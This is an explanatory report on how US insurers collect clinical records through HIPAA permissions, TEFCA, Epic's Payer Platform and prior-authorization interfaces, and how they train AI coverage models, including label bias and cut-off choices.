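A model trained on four insurers' records will usually be better than one trained on a single insurer's, especially for rare conditions. A vendor may combine the records as "data aggregation" under HIPAA, but only if each insurer's contract authorizes it. HIPAA defines data aggregation as combining protected health information from two or more covered entities to permit analyses that relate to the operations of "the respective covered entities".

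If two rival insurers hire the same vendor and both authorize aggregation under this permission, each may end up using a model trained on data from the other's patients, although neither has seen the other's notes. They could not achieve this by trading identifiable notes.

The case for aggregation is weakest when someone outside the pool benefits. Four insurers that each contribute records of 50,000 nursing stays and use the resulting model can each argue that the analysis related to their own operations. That argument does not cover a fifth insurer that buys the model a year later, or the vendor's profit from the sale. Holland & Hart, another law firm, reads the rule as allowing aggregation only for the clients' operations, not for the vendor's own purposes. In June 2026, Morgan Lewis wrote that sharing a vendor does not by itself authorize broad secondary use, and that a vendor with permission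 to aggregate data may lack permission to use it for wider AI development.

It is also unclear whether building a model counts as an "analysis". HHS wrote the definition in 2000 for work such as comparing results across organisations, which produces findings for the participants. A model that keeps making recommendations for years goes beyond that, although the word "analysis" is broad enough to include it.

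### A vendor keeping the model

A vendor that wants to keep the model and sell it needs a legal basis for using the records that does not depend on any one insurer's operations. It could seek a research waiver, but each insurer's contract would also have to permit research, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that this is not typical. More often, the better basis is a contract clause that lets the vendor de-identify the records. According to HHS, a business associate may de-identify records only if its contract authorizes this. It may then use the properly de-identified data for any purpose, subject to other laws.

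The arrangement is hardest to defend when the vendor trains on identifiable notes, calls the work a service to the insurer and then keeps the model. When the contract ends, the vendor must return or destroy protected health information where feasible. That duty doesn't cover a model that contains none, so an insurer that wants to own the model must negotiate for it. But if the vendor planned from the start to sell the model, it trained the model at least partly for itself, and neither the insurer's operations nor data aggregation clearly covers that. The vendor's price list and sales presentations could be evidence of that plan.

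HIPAA also bars a covered entity or business associate from disclosing protected health information in exchange for payment from the recipient, unless the patients authorize the sale or an exception applies. In its 2013 rule amendments, HHS interpreted payment to include benefits other than money, so an insurer that gives a vendor two million therapy notes in return for half-price software may be selling them. The exceptions allow an insurer to pay a vendor for work on its behalf. They also allow fees for data disclosed for research, if the fees cover only the cost of preparing and sending the data. The ban does not apply to de-identified data.

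### De-identification, step by step

An insurer or vendor can avoid most of these questions by de-identifying the records before training on them. HIPAA recognises two methods, and the progress notes of the 81-year-old man recovering from a broken hip show how each works.

Under the method called Safe Harbor, the insurer proceeds as follows:

1. It removes 18 kinds of identifier relating to the man, his relatives, his employers and members of his household. These are names; places smaller than a state; dates more exact than a year; telephone numbers; fax numbers; email addresses; Social Security numbers; medical record numbers; health plan numbers; account numbers; licence numbers; vehicle identifiers; device identifiers; web addresses; internet protocol addresses; biometric identifiers such as fingerprints; full-face photographs; and any other unique number, characteristic or code.
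2. It applies the exceptions. It may keep his age, because he is under 90, and the first three digits of his postcode if more than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover.
3. It checks that it has no actual knowledge that what remains could identify him, alone or in combination with other information. If the notes describe him as a former state governor, removing his name is not enough.

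After this, the notes can still record the facts most needed to model nursing stays: that an 81-year-old man spent 17 days in a nursing facility, how far he could walk each week, and that his low mood slowed his progress.

The other method, expert determination, requires someone with suitable statistical knowledge to conclude that the risk of identifying anyone is "very small" and to document the methods and results. HIPAA sets no numerical threshold for that risk. The expert considers who will receive the records, what other information those people could reasonably obtain, and which combinations of details are rare. For example, the expert may allow the month of admission if the insurer groups unusual diagnoses together.

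Morgan Lewis warns that replacing names with made-up values or tokens does not meet either standard on its own, because anyone with the key can reverse the replacement. HIPAA does let an insurer attach a code to a de-identified record so that it can later match the record to a member, as long as the insurer does not derive the code from information about the person or disclose how to reverse it.

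Free text used to be the main obstacle to de-identifying health records. In 2020, Greene wrote that automated removal of identifiers could be imperfect, that manual removal was slow and costly, and that qualified experts were scarce. By June 2026, Morgan Lewis wrote that AI could make the process more efficient for clinical notes and discharge summaries, with validation and human oversight. Tools like those insurers use to read notes for coverage decisions can help prepare the same notes for training.

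Creating de-identified data is a listed operation, so the insurer needs no authorization to do it. Greene argues that the insurer's later plans for the data make no difference, so it may de-identify notes in order to sell them to an AI developer. A developer that receives only de-identified data may not need a HIPAA contract. HHS confirms in *If a CSP receives and maintains only information that has been de-identified* that a cloud company holding only such data is not a business associate. HIPAA does not require recipients of de-identified data to promise that they will not try to identify people.

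In Greene's opinion, the minimum necessary duty also means that AI projects should use de-identified data whenever feasible. This protects patients from leaks and is better than sharing identifiable notes, but it takes the records out of HIPAA entirely. A rule meant to limit what insurers do with records therefore encourages a step that removes HIPAA's limits.

Some restrictions still apply to de-identified data. The insurer's contracts may limit how it uses the data, and data that meets HIPAA's de-identification standard may still count as personal data in California and the European Union, which use different tests. A model trained on de-identified notes also has to process identifiable ones when it runs, because the insurer needs to know whose request it is deciding. HIPAA's payment rules govern that step.

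### Can a trained model contain patients' records?

If a developer trains a model on identifiable records, the model's legal status depends partly on what it retains. A scoring formula with 40 weights summarises hundreds of thousands of people, and nobody could normally recover one patient's notes from it. Some other methods store training cases to compare new cases with them. Large language models fall in between. They do not keep a copy of their training text, but researchers have prompted them to reproduce passages of it word for word.

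HIPAA protects health information if there is a reasonable basis to believe that someone could use it to identify a person. A language model that can reproduce a therapist's note with the patient's name plausibly meets that test. Similarly, Morgan Lewis advises organisations to check whether the process of generating synthetic data, which are artificial records that developers create from real ones, could reveal real people, and not to assume that the result is de-identified.

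If a model contains protected health information, the sale ban applies, so a vendor cannot sell the model freely. The vendor must also return or destroy that information when its contract ends, if feasible. If the vendor says it cannot remove one insurer's notes from a finished model, HIPAA requires it to keep protecting the information and to limit further use to the purposes that make return or destruction infeasible. That would rule out licensing the model to new customers.

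HHS has come closest to addressing this in its proposal of 27 December 2024 for stronger cybersecurity rules, summarised in its *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM*. The proposal addresses protected information in "AI training data, prediction models, and algorithm data" that a regulated organisation maintains, according to the law firm Frost Brown Todd's *Proposed HIPAA Security Rule Requires AI Governance*. *AI in Health Care*, a compliance article, adds that organisations would have to keep a written inventory of AI software that handles such information. The proposal suggests HHS thinks a prediction model can contain patients' information, though not that every model does.

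The proposal concerns security, however, so it would govern how an insurer protects a model, not whether it may train one. HHS now lists July 2027 for final action, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), and the firm suspects that HHS will adopt only the less controversial parts.

If the model contains no protected information, HIPAA does not govern it. The insurer can delete every note and keep using the model, or sell the model to a competitor, and the patients whose notes trained it have no claim on it. Some reformers would require consent before training or make companies delete models they built without permission, but HIPAA currently requires neither.

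### What regulators have said

HHS has not said whether an insurer that trains a utilization-review model is conducting operations or research, or whether a vendor may improve its own product under the management and administration clause. Lawyers rely on statements from 2000 and 2008, when HHS was thinking about database searches and record exchanges. In January 2025, the head of its civil rights office reminded health plans and providers to comply with HIPAA when they use AI tools, but did not resolve either question.

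In December 2025, HHS asked for comments on how to speed up the use of AI in clinical care, and it received more than 7,000. According to The HIPAA Journal's *HHS Provides Update on its Artificial Intelligence RFI* (2026), officials reported in mid-2026 that respondents wanted better coordination among HHS agencies, help with implementation and governance, and guidance on which tools work well. The plans officials reported concerned adoption and medical devices, not the use of patients' records to train models.

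There is no known public HIPAA penalty for training a model. This is weak evidence that insurers and vendors are following the rules, because HHS relies heavily on complaints and breach reports. Training rarely produces either, and patients cannot see it. However, under the contract terms in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, a business associate must make its internal practices, books and records on protected health information available to HHS, which could use them to find out what data a vendor trained on and for whom.

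## How clinical records reach insurers

HIPAA lets insurers use almost any clinical record they hold to run their own operations, so what they can do with AI depends largely on how many records they can collect and how easily. Bills already reach insurers in a standard electronic format, but the clinical notes supporting them still often travel by fax, mail or upload to an insurer's website, and clinic staff must find and send each one. Hospitals, software companies and federal agencies are replacing this manual work with electronic methods, which differ in who starts the exchange and how freely the provider can refuse.

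| Route | Records involved | Who starts the exchange | Must the provider answer? | Limits on reuse beyond HIPAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart requests and claim attachments | Notes, images and test results that support one bill | The insurer, by a request or a standing rule | No, but the insurer may refuse to pay | Any in the provider's contract |
| Direct links to hospital systems | Chosen types of record on the insurer's members | The hospital turns on the link, and software then releases records | No | Any in the contract or the platform's terms |
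| TEFCA, the national network | One patient's records for a stated period | The insurer, with a code for its purpose | Not for payment or operations | Any that the two sides agree |
| Prior authorization interfaces | Answers to the insurer's questions, with supporting records | The provider, when it orders care | Only if it wants approval | Any in the provider's contract |

### Chart requests and claim attachments

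In a chart request, the insurer receives a bill, decides it needs more evidence and asks the provider for part of the record. An insurer can also set a standing rule, such as requiring the surgeon's notes with every bill for spinal surgery. HHS's *Administrative Simplification; Adoption of Standards for Health Care Claims Attachments Transactions* (2026) is the first federal rule to set electronic formats for both kinds of exchange. Congress called for such formats in 1996. HHS proposed some in 2005 but did not adopt them because commenters persuaded it that the technology was immature. Providers and insurers have until 26 May 2028 to comply.

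Under the rule, the insurer sends its request in one standard message and the provider replies in another, which contains the documents. These can be structured clinical documents with labelled sections that software can sort, PDFs, or scanned images. HHS expects the change to save about $782 million a year and cost about $478 million.

The rule does not limit how much documentation an insurer may ask for. One commenter wanted HHS to stop insurers from adding new demands after they receive the first documents. Another feared that insurers would start to require records for vaccines and routine child visits. HHS replied that its standards govern the format and content of the exchange, not insurers' business practices or "the quantum of documentation they may require". It also argued that insurers can already make such demands by fax, so a new format would not cause them to ask for more.

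As HHS says, the standard format gives insurers no new rights. But the work of sending and reading faxes has probably limited their requests, and that limit is weakening because a standard format makes notes easier to send and AI makes them easier to read. An insurer that can collect notes on 50,000 bills with little effort has less reason to ask only about the bills it doubts. The minimum necessary duty still applies, but insurers largely judge for themselves whether their requests meet it.

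A provider may refuse a request for records, but it then risks losing the payment. In 2024 HFMA, an association of health care finance managers, published a discussion among hospital executives that cites a study of denied claims. In the study, insurers initially denied nearly 15% of claims, and private insurers reversed 54.3% of their denials after repeated appeals and exchanges of records. Christopher Ballesteros of Peterson Health in Texas described insurers that ask for records before processing a bill, then deny it for lack of records they already have. He would like to send only the minimum, to avoid giving insurers "more ammunition", but finds that difficult to do.

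Once an insurer receives the notes, HIPAA's ordinary permissions govern how it can reuse them. One commenter asked HHS to mention fraud detection in its definition of an attachment. HHS answered that the definition already let insurers use attachments for that kind of administrative purpose.

### Direct links to hospital record systems

Epic, whose record software many large American hospitals use, also sells Payer Platform, which connects those hospitals to insurers. A hospital's notes and test results go to the insurer, and the insurer's claims data and lists of missing care appear on the clinician's screen.

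A hospital chooses whether to connect to the platform, but once connected, it may not need to act on each request. Wellcare (2023), an insurer that belongs to Centene, told doctors that the platform "automatically releases appropriate clinical records to health plans". In an ordinary chart request, a hospital employee sees what the insurer wants and can object. With automatic release, the hospital makes that judgement once, when it sets up the connection, and the same settings then apply to every patient they cover.

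Wellcare began with risk adjustment, through which Medicare Advantage and some other programmes pay insurers more for sicker members. Notes that document a chronic illness can therefore raise an insurer's income. Wellcare planned to move on to quality measures and then to test prior authorization. Dolores Perez, who manages insurer contracts at Inova Health System in Virginia, told the HFMA panel that many insurers used the platform only for risk adjustment and quality measures in Medicare and Medicaid, where they benefited, and not for their commercial plans.

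Some hospitals instead give an insurer's staff accounts on their record systems. AdventHealth gives access to insurers that pay it under value-based contracts, limits each insurer to its own members' records, and regularly checks that each insurer employee with an account still needs it. Sheila Augustine of Nebraska Medicine said that her organisation could restrict UnitedHealthcare to its own members but could not hide a particular visit, such as one for Botox that a patient had paid for and did not want the insurer to know about. A hospital with this limitation would have to close that insurer's access to honour a patient's right to keep a self-paid visit from the insurer.

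David Lombardi of Emcara Health, which provides care in patients' homes, refused to give insurers direct access to records, partly because an insurer might see notes from before a patient joined its plan or after the patient left. Emcara sends files through a secure transfer instead. Brittany Roth of Phelps Health in Missouri, which was still considering Payer Platform, understood that Phelps could hold back whole types of record, such as behavioural health.

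The figures for the platform's benefits come from an undated marketing sheet by Epic, its vendor. Epic reports that one collaboration with Humana completed 53% of prior authorizations for the included services instantly. It also reports that Mayo Clinic, working with Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota, had 80% fewer denials involving requests for clinical information and was paid 22 days sooner on expensive claims. Baptist, another health system, earned more than $1 million in extra revenue after Humana's data helped its clinicians document patients' illnesses, according to Epic.

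These results are plausible but narrow. Epic does not list the services behind the 53%, which may have been easy to approve. Mayo's figure covers only denials in which the insurer wanted more information. An insurer that already has the notes should issue fewer of those, even if it denies as many claims on other grounds. Baptist's extra revenue has little to do with faster decisions, but it suggests that hospitals and insurers have another reason to connect, since both can earn more when the record shows sicker patients.

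The hospital executives were less impressed. Nebraska Medicine gave UnitedHealthcare more access and expected denials after billing to fall, but they did not. Sheldon Pink of Methodist Health in Dallas, who had connected Humana, worried that insurers with more data "may find new reasons not to adjudicate claims". Perez said that Epic's software included no measures of whether the sharing worked, and that UnitedHealthcare's first scorecard covered only quality measures. This evidence has its own bias, because the panel's sponsor, MRO, sells record-exchange services to hospitals. Most of the links were also new at the time.

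### Contract terms that bar use in claims processing

Perez gave the clearest account of a limit on reuse. Inova let a few insurers receive records through Payer Platform, but the information was "not to be used for claims processing". Insurers could use it for purposes such as risk adjustment and closing gaps in care. She also said that the platform required no contract with the insurers, although everyone had to follow "the rules of the road". It is unclear from her account whether the ban was in a signed contract, in the platform's common terms or only in Inova's understanding of the arrangement. In May 2024, however, Inova began sharing records with UnitedHealthcare specifically to decide claims, hoping to end manual requests.

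A hospital that wants to ban an insurer from reusing its records would have to enforce the ban through a contract, because HIPAA permits the reuse and HHS does not enforce private agreements between hospitals and insurers. The hospital could sue for breach or shut off the data connection, but it would first have to detect the breach, and it sees only the insurer's decisions.

A hospital's data-sharing contract with an insurer could require the insurer to keep the shared records apart from its claims system, log who opens them and let an auditor inspect the logs. It could also require each denial to list the documents behind it. If a denial then cited a therapy note that the hospital had supplied only for quality measurement, the hospital would have evidence that the insurer had used the note for another purpose.

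Even that method would not reveal whether the insurer had trained a model on the notes, because a model's output does not identify the records used to train it. An insurer could also argue that training is not "claims processing." A hospital that wants to prevent or detect such training would need contract terms that explicitly ban it, specify whether the ban covers de-identified copies, and give the hospital a right to inspect the insurer's training data. Smaller hospitals are unlikely to win such terms. Ballesteros said that his system had "little leverage" to hold insurers accountable for anything.

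### TEFCA and its purpose codes

The Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA) is a federal framework that lets separate health record networks exchange records under one set of rules. Congress called for it in 2016, and it began operating in December 2023. An HHS office, ASTP/ONC, sets the policy, and its contractor, the Sequoia Project, oversees the networks. A hospital or insurer joins through one of 11 approved networks or through a company already connected to one.

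*Data Liquidity, Affordability, and Access* (ASTP/ONC, 2026) reports that the networks had exchanged about 10 million documents before 2025 and 464 million by the end of that year. In June 2026, HHS announced a total of more than one billion records, according to *TEFCA Expansion Signals Heightened Federal Scrutiny of Health Information Sharing* by the lawyer Maitland (2026).

Every request carries a code that states its purpose, and anyone who uses a code attests that the request meets the rules for it. The code determines whether the provider has to answer and whether it may charge. The Sequoia Project's *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP): Exchange Purposes (XPs)* (2026), in force since 3 August, sets these terms:

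| Purpose | Code | Must a provider answer? | May it charge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment, for a vetted provider | T-TRTMNT | Yes | No |
| Treatment, other requests | T-TREAT | It should | No |
| A patient's access to their own records | T-IAS | Yes | No |
| Payment | T-PYMNT | It may | Yes |
| Health care operations | T-HCO and six narrower codes | It should | Yes |

In TEFCA's rules, "should" is a recommendation, so a provider can decline an insurer's request for records for payment or operations purposes. Utilization review counts as payment, which means a hospital has no duty under TEFCA to supply the notes an insurer uses to decide coverage.

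An earlier version of the operations rules would have required providers, from 16 February 2026, to answer requests made under the operations codes for care coordination, quality reporting and HEDIS, a standard set of quality measures for health plans. The Sequoia Project's *DRAFT* (2025) of the revised rules shows this requirement deleted. The final revision, which took effect on 15 February 2026, left those answers optional.

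In the same revision, the Sequoia Project's *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP): Exchange Purpose (XP) Implementation* (2026) kept the purpose codes for care coordination and HEDIS and added four more: quality assessment and improvement (T-HCO-QAI), population-based activities (T-HCO-POP), patient safety (T-HCO-PTSAFETY) and performance review (T-HCO-PERF). The new codes' descriptions closely follow the first two groups of activities in HIPAA's definition of operations. No code mentions training a model, so that question remains as open as it is under HIPAA.

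Only health plans and providers that HIPAA covers, or contractors acting for them, may send operations requests. The requester must state the period for which it wants records, and an insurer must supply the patient's member number if it knows it. These details help a hospital check that the insurer covers the patient. Organisations must also consider HIPAA's minimum necessary standard when they answer operations requests, according to The Sequoia Project's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

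A hospital may also treat insurers differently from one another. ASTP/ONC's *Common Agreement 2.1* (2024) bars networks from discriminatory limits on exchange, and the terms for hospitals and insurers contain a similar rule, but neither rule now applies to optional codes. A hospital can answer one insurer and ignore its rival, charge a fee, limit the data or insist on receiving data in return. TEFCA's governing council will reconsider the exemption in February 2028. It also reviews the optional codes twice a year and may recommend steps towards making answers mandatory. The right to decline depends on rules that TEFCA's managers can amend without a new act of Congress.

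TEFCA itself does little to limit reuse. Under The Sequoia Project's *TEFCA Glossary* (2026), information stops being "TEFCA Information" for an insurer once the insurer adds it to its own system of records. HIPAA and other law then govern it. The insurer and the organization supplying the records could agree to a stricter limit in their terms for optional requests, but if the insurer broke it, the Sequoia Project's rules would leave them to settle the dispute themselves.

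### Can refusing an insurer be information blocking?

A refusal that TEFCA permits may still be unlawful. The 21st Century Cures Act, which called for TEFCA, separately prohibits information blocking, meaning practices likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information. Maitland stresses that this ban applies whether or not an organization joins TEFCA, which is voluntary under federal law, although states or insurers may require it.

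The ban on information blocking covers providers, developers of certified record software, and health information networks, but generally not insurers. An insurer may therefore complain about a hospital that withholds records, but a hospital usually cannot bring the same complaint against an insurer. The ban also applies to requests made for purposes other than treatment. When HHS wrote the detailed rules in 2020, it explained that they may require a disclosure that HIPAA only permits. A hospital's refusal to send records to an insurer can therefore count as information blocking.

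Several things make that outcome less likely. A provider breaks the law only if it knows that its practice is unreasonable and likely to interfere with exchange. HHS's rules also contain exceptions, including for privacy, security and requests that are infeasible. Another lets a provider offer a different technical method if it cannot agree terms for the one requested. Three cases show where the line probably falls:

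- A hospital that declines to join Payer Platform but sends the same notes by secure file transfer has a good defence, because the insurer still gets the information.
- A hospital that removes a patient's psychiatric history from a request about knee surgery also has a good defence, since HIPAA obliges it to send only what the purpose needs.
- A hospital that refuses every lawful quality request from one insurer, because it suspects that the insurer will use the notes to deny claims, is in a weaker position. No exception covers that suspicion as such, so the hospital would have to argue that its refusal was reasonable.

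Maitland reports penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but that maximum applies to software developers and networks, while providers risk lower Medicare payments. When the officials Maitland quotes promised stricter enforcement in June 2026, they emphasised patients' access to their own records, which suggests that disputes between hospitals and insurers are not their priority. For most hospitals, the risk that an insurer won't pay a bill is a stronger reason to send the records it wants than the risk of a penalty.

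### Records obtained under a false treatment purpose

Companies have a reason to misstate why they want records, because answers are required for some purposes and optional for others. A treatment request must be answered, is free, and is exempt from the duty to share only the minimum necessary information. In a draft of its treatment rules, The Sequoia Project (2026) acknowledges that a required response gives the requester "broad, automated access" to patients' records.

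In January 2026, Epic and several health systems sued Health Gorilla, an approved TEFCA network, and other companies in federal court in California. They allege that some of the defendants posed as care providers on national exchange networks, obtained nearly 300,000 patients' records and offered them to lawyers looking for clients. Health Gorilla has denied wrongdoing.

An earlier dispute is closer to insurers' business. In 2024 Epic restricted access for some customers of Particle Health, a company that retrieves records from exchange networks, saying they had falsely claimed to be requesting records for treatment. Particle then sued Epic under antitrust law, alleging that its real aim was to protect its Payer Platform from a competitor. In September 2025 a judge allowed part of the case to proceed. Both companies' accounts could be partly true, since a company can have good reasons to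 stop misuse of records and also profit from blocking a rival's access to them.

The two lawsuits matter to insurers because they test who can detect and punish a false code, though neither accuses an insurer of posing as a doctor. Patients rarely learn of a request for their records, so the task falls to hospitals, software companies and regulators. Maitland notes that more than 75 health systems have asked for independent vetting and fraud monitoring, and that ASTP/ONC has hired an outside auditor and promised to refer suspected fraud for investigation.

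ASTP/ONC had already required extra vetting, explaining that the need "became apparent" once networks began using the compulsory treatment code. Before using the code, a provider must now supply its business and care addresses, its national provider number and proof that HIPAA covers it. But the July 2026 revision also made the code available to every covered provider that passes this vetting. ASTP/ONC's *Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA) Update* (2026) had set this as a goal, so that all such providers "can compel a response for Treatment".

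The wider code could give insurers an indirect but lawful route to records that they could not compel a hospital to send them. Providers can use the code if they have clinical responsibility for a patient under a value-based arrangement, and that condition does not exclude clinics owned by insurers. Such a clinic could compel another hospital to send a patient's chart for treatment, and HIPAA would then let the clinic share what the insurer needs for payment or quality work.

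### The prior authorization interfaces due in January 2027

The other new route starts with the provider. In 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare and oversees Medicaid, ordered many insurers to build interfaces by 1 January 2027 that let doctors' software handle prior authorization. The rule covers Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, the Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP) and plans for individuals on the federal insurance marketplace, but not employers' plans.

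For the woman with back pain, the exchange would work as follows:

1. Her doctor orders the MRI scan, and the clinic's software asks her insurer whether it requires prior authorization.
2. If it does, the insurer returns its requirements and a questionnaire, for example on how many weeks of physical therapy she has had and whether she has weakness in a leg.
3. The software fills in what it can from her record, and the clinic's staff complete the rest.
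4. The software sends the answers and any supporting documents, and the insurer returns its decision or a request for more.

According to CMS (2026), the 2024 rule also gave most of these insurers seven calendar days to decide a standard request and 72 hours for an urgent one. Marketplace plans kept an older limit of 15 days for standard requests.

In August 2026, Axios' *Insurer reviews get an automation boost* reported that Epic had started to offer the first step, with data from UnitedHealthcare, Aetna and Network Health, and that another 16 insurers were testing it. The tool did not yet gather the evidence of medical necessity or send it to the insurer. Ryan Bohochik of Epic expected AI to take on more of that work, pulling details from the record and leaving only the hardest cases to human reviewers.

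A questionnaire could protect privacy better than an attachment, because a clinic asked for six specific facts has no reason to send 40 pages of notes. In comments to HHS, the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2026) asked for standard questionnaires to become the main method and for less reliance on attachments, mainly because attachments create more work. But the insurer still writes the questions and could add some that serve its other interests.

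The questionnaires could also make it easier to train models that predict approvals. Developers need structured facts paired with decisions, and each completed request would give the insurer both. Insurers now have to extract those facts from free text. The legal uncertainty over training on other records would also apply to these answers.

Another interface in the 2024 rule transfers a patient's records from one insurer to the next. If the patient consents, the old insurer must send the new one up to five years of claims, clinical data and prior authorization decisions. Insurers don't usually need a patient's consent to obtain records. Once the new insurer has the transferred records, it may reuse them as it would any others.

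CMS proposed in April 2026 to extend the system to drugs, which the 2024 rule had left out. Infusions and other drugs that insurers cover as medical care would go through the same interface, while prescriptions under a pharmacy benefit would use separate pharmacy standards. Both requirements would start on 1 October 2027. Insurers would also have to decide drug requests within 24 hours in Medicaid and CHIP and within 72 hours for standard requests to marketplace plans, according to the AHA's summary. The AHA supported the proposal and asked CMS to apply limits of 72 hours, or 24 for urgent cases, to all other care.

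HHS also proposes to adopt the technical standard behind the interfaces as the official HIPAA format for prior authorization, a less prominent part of the proposal that could affect more people. HIPAA's transaction standards apply to health plans in general, not just those in federal programmes, so the change would cover most employers' self-funded plans, which the 2024 rule does not reach. Those plans' administrators would then receive doctors' prior authorization requests in the same structured form.

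## How a model turns records into a coverage recommendation

An insurer may run a request and its supporting notes through several programs before a nurse reviews them. One might compare the billing codes with a list, another might extract facts from the notes, and a third might score the request. These programs make different mistakes, depending largely on what their developers trained them to predict.

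### Five kinds of system

| Kind of system | Input | Output | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-matching rules | Diagnosis and service codes, dates, age | Pay, reject or send to a person | None, because staff write the rules |
| Predictors of need or length of stay | Age, diagnosis, home situation, mobility | Expected days of care, or a suggested place of care | What happened to earlier patients |
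| Language models that read notes | Notes and the text of the coverage criteria | The facts found, and whether they meet each criterion | General text, sometimes with reviewers' past findings |
| Predictors of denial or appeal | The request or bill, the plan, the provider | A probability | Past decisions by insurers or appeal bodies |
| Chart searches for diagnoses | Notes, test results and the codes already billed | Diagnoses missing from the bills | Diagnoses that human coders confirmed |

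A code-matching rule might approve a spinal MRI if the diagnosis code appears on a list of 60. Cigna's PxDx is a well-known example of code matching. Such rules always give the same answer for the same codes, and anyone with the list can check them. But a rule based only on codes would miss the left-leg weakness of the woman with back pain.

A predictor of need works from a description of the patient. For the 81-year-old man with the broken hip, it might use his age, his injury, whether he lives alone and how far he can walk to predict 16 days in a nursing facility. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes one such tool, nH Predict, which investigators found in a presentation about naviHealth, a contractor that managed care after hospital stays for UnitedHealthcare. In the presentation's sample case,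 a coordinator used the tool while the patient was still in hospital "to determine optimal" placement. A forecast like this is a poor limit on coverage. If 16 days is the median for similar patients, about half of them stayed longer, and an insurer that always stopped paying on day 16 would cut those stays short.

A system built on a language model typically handles the MRI request in five steps:

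1. It turns faxes and scanned pages into text.
2. It splits the coverage criteria into separate conditions, such as six weeks of treatment or weakness in a leg.
3. It searches the notes for evidence on each condition.
4. It marks each condition as met, not met or impossible to judge from the notes.
5. It combines the results according to the "and" and "or" in the criteria, and drafts a recommendation.

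A mistake at any step carries through to the recommendation. If the search misses a sentence about the weak leg on page 31 of a fax, a nurse who reads only the summary will not know that the sentence exists.

Some models predict whether an insurer will deny a request or a patient will appeal a denial, rather than whether the patient needs the care. The Senate investigators found that one CVS programme included a suggestion to concentrate on requests with "a significant probability to be denied". In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group explored using AI to predict whether patients would appeal a denial of care after a hospital stay, and whether the appeal would succeed. An insurer could use the same predictions to correct doubtful denials early or to deny care where it expects no appeal.

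Chart searches help the insurer earn more through risk adjustment. According to Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Used ‘Aggressive’ Medicare Strategy* (2026), the Senate Judiciary Committee's majority staff reported that UnitedHealth used AI to support a "robust" workforce that captures diagnoses that raise its payments. An insurer can therefore use the same notes in two ways. The line about the hip patient's low mood might lead a coder to look for depression, a diagnosis that could raise the plan's monthly payment, while a reviewer might read it as a sign that more therapy would achieve little.

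### What the training target teaches a model

Developers rarely have a record of whether past patients needed the care they asked for. They usually have records of what the insurer decided, how much it spent and how long patients stayed, so they train the model to predict one of these instead. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* uses the term "label bias" for the error that results when the substitute differs systematically from the real goal.

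A model trained on past approvals learns how the insurer's reviewers behaved. *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows* (Hughes, 2026) reports a KFF analysis of newly released federal data, which found that insurers' denial rates in 2025 ranged from 2% to 25%. Some of that gap may reflect differences in which services need approval. But suppose two insurers received the same mix of requests, and one approved 98% and the other 75%. Models trained on their decisions would score a typical request at about 0.98 and 0.75, respectively. With a cut-off of 0.80, the first insurer's system would approve the request at once and the second insurer's would send it to a nurse, although the patient and the evidence were identical.

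Mello and colleagues warn that such training treats an insurer's historical denials as "true" signals of what was appropriate, so the model can entrench old errors. The model can also preserve old rules. If last spring an insurer stopped requiring physical therapy before an MRI, most of the decisions in its training data may still reflect the requirement.

CVS's experience shows that a model's objective matters even when its purpose is to approve requests faster. The company tested a model for hospital and other inpatient admissions that it had built to "Maximize Approvals". According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the model threatened profits by approving too many cases that the company thought it should deny. CVS called these "Mistake" approvals, and in testing their rate was ten times higher for care after a hospital stay than for acute hospital admissions. Some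 of them may have been medically right, because CVS defined mistakes by its own view of which requests to deny.

Models that predict length of stay have a similar problem, because the insurer's own decisions affect how long patients stay. The hip patient left the nursing facility when his plan ended coverage on day 17, so his record shows a 17-day stay, whether or not he was ready to go home. After the plan shortens its usual first approval from 20 days to 14, more stays will end on day 14, and a model retrained on those stays will predict shorter ones. The plan could then cite the prediction as evidence that patients need less time.

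Better training targets exist, but they cost more to collect. An insurer could ask independent clinicians to judge a random sample of old requests without seeing the original decisions. It could also track what happened to patients afterwards, such as whether they fell or returned to hospital within a month of leaving a facility.

### A risk score that predicted cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan, 2019) provides the most influential evidence on the choice of target. It examines a commercial risk score that health systems used to select patients for extra help with complex conditions. KFF warns about the same kind of error, using the cost of care as a stand-in for need.

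The researchers used data from one large health system on 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. According to NIHCM, a health care research foundation, they had both the insurance claims that produced each patient's score and the clinical records, so they could compare the score with an independent measure of health based on the number of chronic conditions and test results. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the system automatically identified patients whose scores were at or above the 97th percentile for the programme. It flagged those between the 55th and 96th percentiles for possible enrolment, depending on their doctors' views.

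Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. In the very high-risk group, they had 26.3% more chronic illnesses, as Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported. The model predicted cost, and because of unequal access to care, the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Even when spending was the same, the two groups' needs differed, because spending on Black patients more often went to urgent care, such as emergency visits for complications of diabetes.

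Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those who qualified for extra help. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise that share to 46.5%. They found that the bias fell substantially when the model's target included health as well as spending. The developers could easily have missed the problem because Black and white patients with the same score cost about the same, so testing the model against its own target would have found little wrong.

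The study examined one health system and a score used to allocate extra help, not to refuse coverage. Its lesson also applies to coverage models whose developers treat past use of care as a sign of need. A patient who could not afford the copayments for physical therapy has a short therapy history, so a model could rate the patient's back problem as mild.

### Where to put the cut-off

A score leads to a decision only when someone sets a cut-off, and the right cut-off depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let s be the probability that the patient needs the care, A the loss from approving care that the patient does not need, and D the loss from denying care that the patient does need. Approving a request has an expected loss of (1 − s) × A, because the approval is a mistake only if the care is unneeded. Denying it has an expected loss of s × D. Approving is the better choice when

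(1 − s) × A < s × D, which is the same as s > A / (A + D).

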